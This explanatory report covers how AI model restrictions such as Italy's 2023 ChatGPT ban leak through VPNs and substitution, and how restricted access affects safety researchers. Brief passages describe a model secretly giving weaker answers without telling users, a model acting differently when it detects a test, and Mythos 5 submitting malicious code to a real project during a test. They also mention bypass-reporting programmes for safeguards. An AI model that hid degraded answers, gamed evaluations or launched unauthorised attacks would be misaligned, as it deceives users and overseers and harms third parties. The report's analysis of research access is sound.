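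Copilot was the most obvious alternative for programmers. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether people switched to it by comparing projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. If many had switched, the ban should have reduced productivity less in the supported languages. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and by 8.5% in the others, a difference the researchers consider too small to indicate much switching.

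That difference is in the direction that substitution would produce, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how much people switched, if at all. Taken at face value, the difference would mean that Copilot made up for nearly 40% of the loss in the languages it supported. The results for learning new languages point the other way. It seems unlikely that many people switched within four weeks, because Copilot cost money, whereas ChatGPT had a free version.

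### Leakage during the ban

Many Italians looked for a way round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day and averaged about 21 points higher that week. They also found that the number of Italians using Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, through unlisted entry points rose by about 9%. These entry points are harder for websites to recognise.

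Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, found similar signs in searches and social media. The search terms that rose fastest alongside "ChatGPT" included several for free VPNs and one for PizzaGPT, a chatbot set up as a substitute. They also collected 15,005 Italian posts about the ban from Twitter (now X) and read a random sample of 750 in detail. Seventeen explained how to get round the ban with a VPN, 14 came from people who said they were using one, and 11 advertised other chatbots.

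A figure from AtlasVPN attracted more attention. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported the company's claim that VPN traffic from Italy had increased by 400%. AtlasVPN sells VPNs, so it benefits from such stories. Even if the figure is right, a large percentage increase can involve few people. If one Italian in 200 had used a VPN before the ban, five times as many would be one in 40.

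These sources are not enough to calculate the leakage share, because none gives the number of ChatGPT users or the number who got back in. Someone who searches for a VPN may give up when asked to pay. The 14 people in the sample of posts are not a measure of leakage either, because people who post about a ban differ from those who only want to finish their homework.

The search data undermine one of Bonabi and colleagues' checks. To test whether VPNs had distorted their results, they repeated the analysis for the first week alone, assuming few people would have had a VPN by then, and got similar results. But searches peaked on the first working day, so the people most eager to keep ChatGPT probably had a VPN within hours. The researchers point out that VPN use would make them underestimate the effect of losing ChatGPT.

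Leakage can also defeat the purpose of a restriction. Some people who posted in support of the ban worried that it would push users towards insecure VPN services. A privacy order may leave users with less privacy than before if it leads them to send their traffic through an unknown company.

### Financial analysts in Italy

Office workers are less free than independent programmers to get round a block. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied 177 financial analysts who covered 112 Italian companies. About a third worked in Italy, judging by the country codes of their office telephones. The study compared them with analysts abroad who covered the same companies, so that news about a company would affect both groups.

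During the ban, the likelihood that analysts in Italy issued an earnings forecast fell by 10.9% relative to that of their foreign colleagues. The Italian group had only about 60 analysts, so a few teams could have influenced the result. The ban also included Italy's public holiday on 25 April, but one day off would explain only part of such a large fall.

The published version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), gives more direct evidence of use. Bertomeu and colleagues ran the analysts' reports through tools that detect AI-generated text and found signs that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. Their forecasts also became less frequent and less accurate. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more AI-written, as one would expect if the loss of ChatGPT was the cause.

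This is the best evidence that a restriction can reduce AI use overall. Such detectors respond to the style of the text, whichever chatbot wrote it, so the signs of AI use should not have fallen if the analysts had all used VPNs or moved to similar tools. Detectors make mistakes, but these could explain the fall only if they changed in Italy just when the ban began.

The 2023 version also reported a large effect on share prices. Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI lost about 9% compared with similar European companies, while the Italian market as a whole did not move significantly. Four weeks without ChatGPT probably do not explain the whole drop, because the exposed companies' shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after it came back. This suggests that investors feared further regulation. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how many people stopped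 using AI.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) examines whether scientists in these countries used ChatGPT less than scientists elsewhere.

The researchers looked for traces of ChatGPT in preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal reviews them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before it existed, then trained a program to tell the originals from the polished versions. The program outperformed two popular commercial detectors, including on papers whose authors had declared that they used AI.

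By August 2023, the program found signs of ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where ChatGPT was allowed. Over the whole period to March 2024, use was higher in countries where it was barred, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and by 2.2 points in a sample mostly from computing, mathematics and physics. The gap opened before Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese alternative, became available to the public at the end of August 2023.

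These figures show that the restriction leaked badly, but they do not give the leakage share. Leakage cannot exceed 100%, so restrictions alone cannot explain why use was twice as high in China. Chinese scientists probably had more demand for help with English. If they would have used ChatGPT in 30% of their preprints without the restriction, about three-quarters of that use leaked through. If they would have used it in 45%, only half did, and the restriction prevented the other half.

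The researchers tried to address this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the barred countries. This comparison is fairer, but over 80% of the preprints from barred countries came from China, so it largely compares China with its neighbours, whose scientists may differ in how much they publish in English, how they write and how used they are to getting round internet blocks.

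There was no significant difference in the first two months after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major public rival. This is weak evidence, because the program flagged only about 3% of biomedical abstracts in those months, barely more than the 2% it had flagged by mistake before ChatGPT existed. With so little use to detect anywhere, it was unlikely to find a gap between countries.

The method has other weaknesses, most of which Bao and colleagues acknowledge. It examines only abstracts, so it misses scientists who used ChatGPT for code or data analysis. It might be sensitive to the particular prompts used in training. In the later months, it could have picked up text from other models with a similar style. Scientists may also be better at finding workarounds than most people, or more motivated to find them, since their careers depend on publishing in English.

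To get around the restriction, early users needed an internet address and a telephone number from a permitted country. Traders made this easy by selling both, along with ready-made accounts and access through intermediary servers. A permanent restriction on a country of over a billion people creates a good market for such services. A ten-week delay in Europe would give traders much less reason to set them up, although ordinary VPNs are already on sale there.

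### Individuals, companies and public bodies

Leakage and substitution vary with who is using the model. A private person who breaks a provider's terms risks little more than losing an account. A company could lose a service it depends on, and might have to explain the breach to customers or auditors. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. Bertomeu and colleagues make the same point about listed companies, which they contrast with self-employed programmers.

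Such rules don't stop all leakage at work. Bao and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the software company Salesforce, in which more than half of those who used generative AI at work used tools their employer had not approved. A bank can block a website on its own computers but not on an employee's phone. A multinational may also benefit lawfully if its American staff can use the model on work for the European offices.

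A company can usually switch easily if it can buy another model through the same cloud platform. Switching is harder for a public body that can use only approved services or only models with a European data zone.

The following figures are invented, and show how the same restriction could affect 1,000 would-be users in each group.

| Group | Leakage | Substitution | People without this model | People without any frontier model |
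|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 30% | 80% | 700 | 140 |
| Companies | 5% | 80% | 950 | 190 |
| Public bodies | 0% | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |

In this example, low leakage has only a modest effect on whether companies have a frontier model, because most can buy another. Public bodies lose far more because they have fewer alternatives. European governments could reduce that loss by approving several suppliers in advance.

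### Open-weight models

When an open-weight model is withheld from the EU, individuals there can still get it easily, but large companies usually obey the licence. Meta's exclusion of the EU from its multimodal Llama 3.2 models therefore mainly affected organisations that could have used them to build products for many people. Consumers lost less, because they could still use foreign products built on the models.

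European developers could also use Mistral's Pixtral as a substitute. It suited teams that could work with any open-weight model that interprets images, but teams that had already built their software around Llama had to redo some of the work to switch, or stay with an older, text-only Llama model.

Open-weight models also limit the harm when a company withholds a closed model, at least for customers who have the hardware and skills to run an open-weight model or can rent access to one from a European cloud company. They help less when the withheld model is much better than any open-weight model.

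Download counts are a poor measure of how much Europeans use a model, because one download may serve a hospital with thousands of staff, and a student may download the same model three times and never run it.

### How far the 2023 results apply in 2026

Substitution is much easier now than it was during the Italian ban. In April 2023, neither Google nor Anthropic officially offered its chatbot to people in Italy. When Meta limited its API to American developers in July 2026, Europeans could still buy frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that withholds a new model also usually keeps selling its previous one. In the worked example, raising the substitution share from 75% to 95% cuts the number of people without any frontier model from 200 to 40, and the loss over 71 days from 39 user-years to about 8.

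Switching can still be difficult. A company may have tested its software with one model for months, and an agent with access to someone's email and calendar is harder to replace than a chatbot. Some products have no close equivalent. European iPhone owners can ask any chatbot a question, but without Siri AI they have no assistant that can act across the phone's apps in the same way.

Trusted access models are another possible exception, because no company sells anything equally capable to the public. Weaker models can still partly replace them, as Hans de Vries argued about Mythos, though they may miss flaws that Mythos would have found.

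Getting around a block on a paid service has probably become harder, because companies now check more than the user's internet address, which the Italian block relied on. It is still easy with some free services.

Losing a model may now do more harm to each person who does go without it. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost it, and many people were still experimenting. Someone who now relies on an AI agent for much of their work would lose far more if it disappeared overnight. The Italian studies are therefore a poor guide to the damage from a sudden withdrawal today. A late launch differs from a withdrawal because people can keep working with the tools they have.

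The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a weak test of whether withholding a model changes what Europeans use, because Anthropic switched it off everywhere, leaving no comparison group. Few people had had time to start relying on it, and no public usage figures seem to show where its users went.

General surveys of AI use would not answer the question either. They count people as users whichever model they choose, so the total can keep rising while a particular model is unavailable. A gap in use between Europe and the United States could also come from differences in income, language or the kinds of work people do.

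A late launch, such as Meta's launch of its Muse agent in the EU, offers a more promising test. If new European users of Muse reduce their use of ChatGPT or Gemini by about as much as they take up Muse, the delay mostly changed which company they used. If their total use of AI rises, the delay had prevented some of that use. Meta can see only how people use its own services, so researchers would need a panel of people who agree to share records from several services.

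## What restricted access means for safety researchers

When a model is unavailable, safety researchers have less use for substitutes than most people. Someone without access to Claude can usually write a letter with ChatGPT instead, but a researcher cannot find out whether Claude deceives its users by testing ChatGPT. How much a restriction harms safety research depends on the kind of access the work needs.

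### What safety research needs from a model

Some safety research needs only a chat app. Researchers who try to bypass a model's safeguards through conversation, or who study how it responds to a distressed teenager, want to see what an ordinary user sees. But companies update their apps often, so two conversations a week apart may involve different hidden instructions or even a different model.

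Comparing models requires API access to a fixed version of each. In a typical study, researchers put the same thousands of questions to several models and repeat each question, because a model's answers can vary. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) defines such work as reproducible if others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This is hard once the company has replaced the version that was tested. For this reason, Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), a review of how laboratories treat outside researchers, recommended clear version labels and stable versions.

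Researchers who study dangerous abilities need a version of the model with fewer safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, the tester can't tell whether it is able to. Some laboratories keep a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing. Testers who use it can better estimate what an attacker could do after breaking the safeguards.

Other studies depend on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Companies often hide this reasoning or show only a summary. Researchers use it, for example, to check whether a model has detected that it is being tested, since a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes this as one of the UK AI Security Institute's research areas.

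The most in-depth safety research requires access to a model's weights, which lets researchers measure what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, or retrain it to see whether its safeguards last. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of open-weight models that work with proteins. The study, which researchers could not have run through a chat interface, found that removing dangerous material from the training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

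| What the research needs | The company withholds only its app from the EU | The company withholds the model on every route |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Lost, unless another company's app offers the model | Lost |
| Fixed version through an API | Survives | Lost |
| Version with fewer safeguards | Depends on the company's approval | Depends on approval, and Europeans may not qualify |
| Visible reasoning | Survives if the API shows it | Lost |
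| Weights, if published | Survive | Copies still work, but the licence may forbid their use |

During Meta's US-only API preview of July 2026, a European with the Meta AI app could try Muse Spark 1.1 by hand but could not run a large comparison on it.

Researchers everywhere usually need approval to use a version of a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic, for example, gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to "vetted individuals and organizations". A regional restriction affects research that uses such versions only if it makes approval harder for Europeans to get.

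### Why workarounds help researchers less

Bao and colleagues found from the wording of abstracts that many scientists in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT used it anyway. They did not have to say how they had polished their English. Safety researchers, however, have to report the model, the version, the dates and how they accessed it. A team that used a VPN would have to disclose that it had breached the provider's terms or leave out a detail that readers need.

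The provider could also close the account halfway through the study. Safety researchers face a higher risk of this than other users because their tests look like misuse. They ask for malware, try to defeat filters and send the same suspicious request hundreds of times. Mozilla recommended a fast-track appeal for researchers whose accounts a company suspends, and a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith research. A researcher who has lied about their location would have a weak claim to either protection.

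Universities add their own obstacles. Ethics committees and funders generally expect researchers to obtain their data lawfully, and a supervisor would be unwise to let a doctoral student base a three-year thesis on an account that the company could close. A university may also buy AI services from the same company and would not want to risk losing that contract. If the company is blocking the model because of a government order, researchers who evade the block could face legal trouble much more serious than a closed account.

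Workarounds can also make results unreliable. A reseller who provides access through an intermediary server may send requests to a cheaper model, and the buyer would struggle to notice. Other researchers in Europe could not lawfully repeat a study that relied on a workaround, so a mistake in it might go uncorrected for longer.

A lawful alternative is to ask a colleague in the United States to run the tests and send back the results, if the company's terms allow it. This works well for a fixed list of questions. It is slow for exploratory work, where each question depends on the previous answer, and it relies on the colleague's time and budget.

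### A comparison interrupted in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it late on 12 June, Belgian time, because of an American order. Suppose a team at a Belgian university was comparing four models on 1,000 tasks, many of which involved finding errors in code. It started with Fable 5 on the day of its release and had finished 300 tasks when the model was withdrawn. The model returned on 1 July with an additional filter. Anthropic said the filter would flag harmless coding requests more often, and that blocked requests would go to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

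The team cannot just run the remaining 700 tasks and add up the scores. Suppose Fable 5 solves 80% of the tasks it answers itself, and Opus 4.8 solves 60% of those it takes over. If the filters redirected 5% of requests before the shutdown and 15% afterwards, the measured score would fall from 79% to 77%. A rival model that scored 78% in both months would trail Fable 5 in the June data and beat it in the July data, although Fable 5 itself had not changed.

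Because Anthropic notifies users when it redirects a request, the team could remove those answers. But the filter catches tasks that resemble hacking, so the remaining tasks would no longer be a fair sample of the original 1,000. The team would have to remove the same tasks for all four models, and its conclusions would then apply only to the kinds of task that were left.

Some of the June answers might be unusable for another reason. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic at first, without telling users, had Fable 5 give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Anthropic soon changed the model to refuse these requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to notify the user in either case. Much safety research involves training and testing models, so it could have triggered the original restriction. A team that asked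 such questions on the first day would not know which answers to trust.

The safest course is to rerun all 1,000 tasks on all four models in July, since the other companies may also have changed their models in the meantime. The 300 June results still accurately record how the service behaved that week, but nobody can reproduce them. The team could also use them to measure how much the new filter hinders ordinary programmers, by comparing results on the same 300 tasks before and after the shutdown.

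If the team is studying the safeguards themselves, the new filter changes what the team set out to measure. A way round the safeguards that worked on 11 June may fail on 2 July. The team can report both results, but it has to describe them as findings about two versions of a service. They are weak evidence of whether the underlying model had become safer.

The Belgian team's American competitors lost Fable 5 at the same time, so the delay does not put the team behind them. A restriction on Europe alone would have let an American group finish in June and publish first. The June shutdown is therefore a better example of the harm from sudden withdrawal than of the harm from regional restrictions.

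Researchers reacted publicly that month to the hidden restriction as well as the shutdown. *Behold Mythos!* reported that the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the secret weakening of answers "shockingly hostile". Tech Jack Solutions (2026) wrote that researchers had signed open letters demanding the models' return. According to Nolan, the British MP Al Carns said researchers were among those who had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. No detailed account of an interrupted European experiment seems to have appeared, so it is unclear how many experiments were interrupted.

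### Foreign researchers in the United States

When access to a model is restricted by location, researchers can get around the restriction by travelling, which is simple but expensive. A German researcher, for example, can spend a semester at Berkeley and use the model there. The June directive would have prevented this because it covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

Christakis quotes a former American official who called it "absurd" to allow exports of advanced AI chips to China while barring Canadians in the United States from a leading model.

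If Anthropic had been able to check nationality and had kept Fable 5 running for Americans, a professor with an international research group would have had to keep French and Indian members from using the model while American doctoral students on the same project continued. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of people who use AI. Such controls would be especially awkward for a university, because research groups constantly share code, accounts and results.

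The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of them presumably work on safety, so an order meant to make a model safer could have removed people testing it. The partial exemption of 26 June solved this for Anthropic's staff, but most universities were probably not among the approved organisations.

### The UK institute and the AI Office

Governments can test models that independent researchers cannot access. The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on agreements with the companies.

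By April 2026 the institute had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. That month it was also able to test Mythos Preview and publish an assessment, which found a significant leap in ability but could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems. In other tests, The Star reported, the institute had models from Anthropic and OpenAI carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which they did much faster than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human would need.

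Europe had little comparable information. The Decoder reported that Politico had asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos, and only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic. Those talks had given the agency some insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it. The Commission would not say whether the AI Office had access.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
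|---|---|---|
| Relevant staff | More than 100 technical staff | About 40 in the AI safety unit |
| How it gets models | Voluntary agreements | Cooperation, and legal powers since August 2026 |
| Published record | At least 16 models tested by April 2026 | No formal evaluation announced by early December |
| Main weakness | A company can say no | Few staff, and no power over models outside the EU market |

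The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people. By either count, the unit is less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff, and it also has to supervise companies.

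The AI Office has struggled to hire. The Decoder attributes this to rigid pay scales and to hiring procedures that take months, during which candidates accept other jobs, while the UK institute can pay above standard rates. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has still recruited some strong people, including a researcher from the UK institute. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

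The British advantage became less secure in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute, although it gave it to comparable American bodies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. Anthropic did not explain the decision. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called Mythos 5.1 the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release.

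Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand access to models on the EU market, and ENISA received Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Next Web pointed out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. ENISA would learn much less about what an attacker could do if it is testing a version with full safeguards.

The UK institute has the people to test a new model but no right to access one. The AI Office has that right for models sold in the EU, but a unit of about 40 people would struggle to examine several at once, so it would probably need the outside experts whom the Act allows it to appoint.

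The UK AI Security Institute's experience also partly explains why companies are cautious about deep access. In July 2026 the institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later published a study of why the model had pursued this unauthorised attack, and research of that kind depends on deep access. But a university department with two engineers could also lose control of a test, as this well-funded public institute did.

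### Laboratories' researcher programmes

Several laboratories have their own programmes for outside researchers. Mozilla divides them into programmes that let selected outsiders test a model before its release and programmes that help researchers use the API. The API programmes normally follow the same country rules as the API itself, so they reduce the cost of research where access already exists but don't help researchers in the EU if the company blocks the API there.

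Trusted access programmes can give safety researchers access to restricted models. According to The Next Web, some European research institutions had obtained Mythos through Project Glasswing by June. But the programme was built for people who defend software, so a team studying deception or manipulation may not meet its criteria. The June directive also showed that a government can end such access for foreigners in an evening.

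After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit ways to bypass the model's cyber safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The draft criteria are how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

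A shared scale might reassure researchers. Amazon's team reported a bypass, which eventually led to everyone losing access to the model for almost three weeks. Another team might reasonably worry that reporting a minor finding would set off the same reaction, and keep quiet.

In all these programmes, the company under examination chooses the researchers. It may prefer people who ask convenient questions, or people it already knows, most of whom live near San Francisco or London. Mozilla therefore recommended a programme run by an independent intermediary. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, but the intermediary would still need each company to supply its models.

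### What the Code of Practice offers outside evaluators

The Code of Practice has two main provisions on outside testing. Both apply when a company that has signed the code's safety chapter provides a model with systemic risk.

| | Before release: Appendix 3.5 | After release: Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Qualified evaluators independent of the company | An "adequate number" of independent evaluators, chosen by published criteria |
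| What they can use | The version with the fewest safeguards, its reasoning and, where appropriate, data from inside the model | The most capable version on the market, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Time or cost | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Free access |
| Exceptions | The model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the company finds no qualified evaluator | The model is no riskier than one already assessed |

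These provisions cover nearly everything on the list of research needs. The only major gap is that companies don't have to let researchers download the weights. The 20 days are also generous by current standards. Fable 5 disappeared after only four working days, including its launch day.

Measure 3.5 also protects evaluators from retaliation, both legal and technical, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In return, an evaluator must not:

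- intentionally disrupt the service without permission;
- intentionally misuse confidential user data;
- intentionally create a significant risk to public safety;
- use the findings as a threat;
- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

That procedure can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless publishing would make the risk much worse. The company also must not train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission, because a model trained on a test can pass it without being any safer.

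The Code helps researchers least where Europeans have lost access to a model. Its free access after release covers versions "made available on the market", so it does not extend to a model that a company has kept out of the EU altogether. A researcher in Vienna can use Measure 3.5 to ask for deeper access to a model already on sale in Austria, but not to obtain one withheld from the EU.

The Code also doesn't require any of the evaluators to be European, so a company could meet both provisions with teams from California and London. It doesn't specify how many evaluators are "adequate", and it lets a company give fewer people access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The protection from retaliation seems to cover only evaluators working under the measure, so a student who finds a flaw through an ordinary paid account would still depend on the company's goodwill.

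The independence requirement could exclude some university groups. The AI Office's text defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A group funded mainly by grants from the company would probably fail this test, and AI companies fund a good deal of safety research. The rule is sensible, but it further reduces the already small number of qualified evaluators.

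Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has made neither promise. A signatory that received an American order like the one in June would also have to stop giving foreign evaluators access, whatever it had promised in Europe.

### Experts working for the Commission

The only remedy that does not require the company's consent is an evaluation by experts the AI Office appoints, because the Commission can fine a company that refuses access. The Commission can also draw on its scientific panel, whose 60 members began two-year terms in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*.

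However, an appointed expert would answer the Commission's questions, and the Act's confidentiality rules would probably limit what they could publish. Their work would help regulators decide whether a model is safe enough, but it would be less useful to other scientists, who need to see the method and data before they can build on a result.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, mentions a Hungarian plan that goes beyond testing and would place EU safety teams inside the laboratories. She considers access necessary but insufficient, because a company also decides what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification of such choices, so that companies would have to disclose them but remain free to decide them. Outside researchers could use these disclosures even for a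 model they cannot run, since they don't need the weights to criticize a decision to stop testing early.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Once a team has downloaded an open-weight model, the version never changes and no company or government can switch it off. Researchers can examine its inner workings, weaken its safeguards by retraining it, and give other teams the exact file name so they can repeat the work. If the Belgian team had included an open-weight model in its comparison, that part of the study would have continued normally through June.

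Falling back on open-weight models works best for questions about language models in general. If a method for detecting deception works on several open models, it may well work on closed ones. Researchers cannot study a particular company's filters this way, because an open-weight model running on their own machine does not have them.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months, which doesn't matter for many studies. Anthropic found that even the vulnerabilities that alarmed the US government in June were within reach of Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The lag matters most when researchers want to know whether a new danger has appeared, because by definition it appears first in the strongest model. If they have to wait six months for an open model of similar ability, people will have been using the closed one all that time.

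The largest open models also need expensive hardware. A group without its own computing cluster can rent one, but a month of experiments may cost more than a year of API access. European universities with access to a public supercomputer are better placed if the machine has enough suitable chips and a short waiting list.

### How much research is lost

Regional restrictions have probably done little harm to safety research so far. Many safety researchers work in the United States or the United Kingdom, or use open-weight models. Late releases had become rare by early 2026, and even during the Claude 3 Opus delay, European researchers could use the model through the API. They can also read what the UK AI Security Institute publishes, whether or not they can repeat its tests.

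The opposing argument starts from how few people can check the newest models. Suppose five independent teams test a model and each has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is about 83%, but it falls to about 66% if two European teams lose access. With fifty teams, losing two would make almost no difference. By this reasoning, excluding Europeans does little harm when a model is on general sale and thousands of people test it every day, but much more when only a handful of approved teams can test a restricted version.

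Research teams also differ in which failures they are likely to look for. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Hungarian or Maltese, and an American evaluator has little reason to test those languages. European researchers with API access could test the public version of a model for such failures, but they would need the version with fewer safeguards to find out what the model could do once a safeguard had failed.

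The second argument has become stronger in 2026 for two reasons. Companies now limit their most capable cyber models to approved users, and the UK institute, on which other European countries could partly rely, did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. For models on general sale, the first argument still fits the evidence better. In both cases, a researcher in Europe is more likely to lack approval for the version they need than to find the public model blocked in their country.
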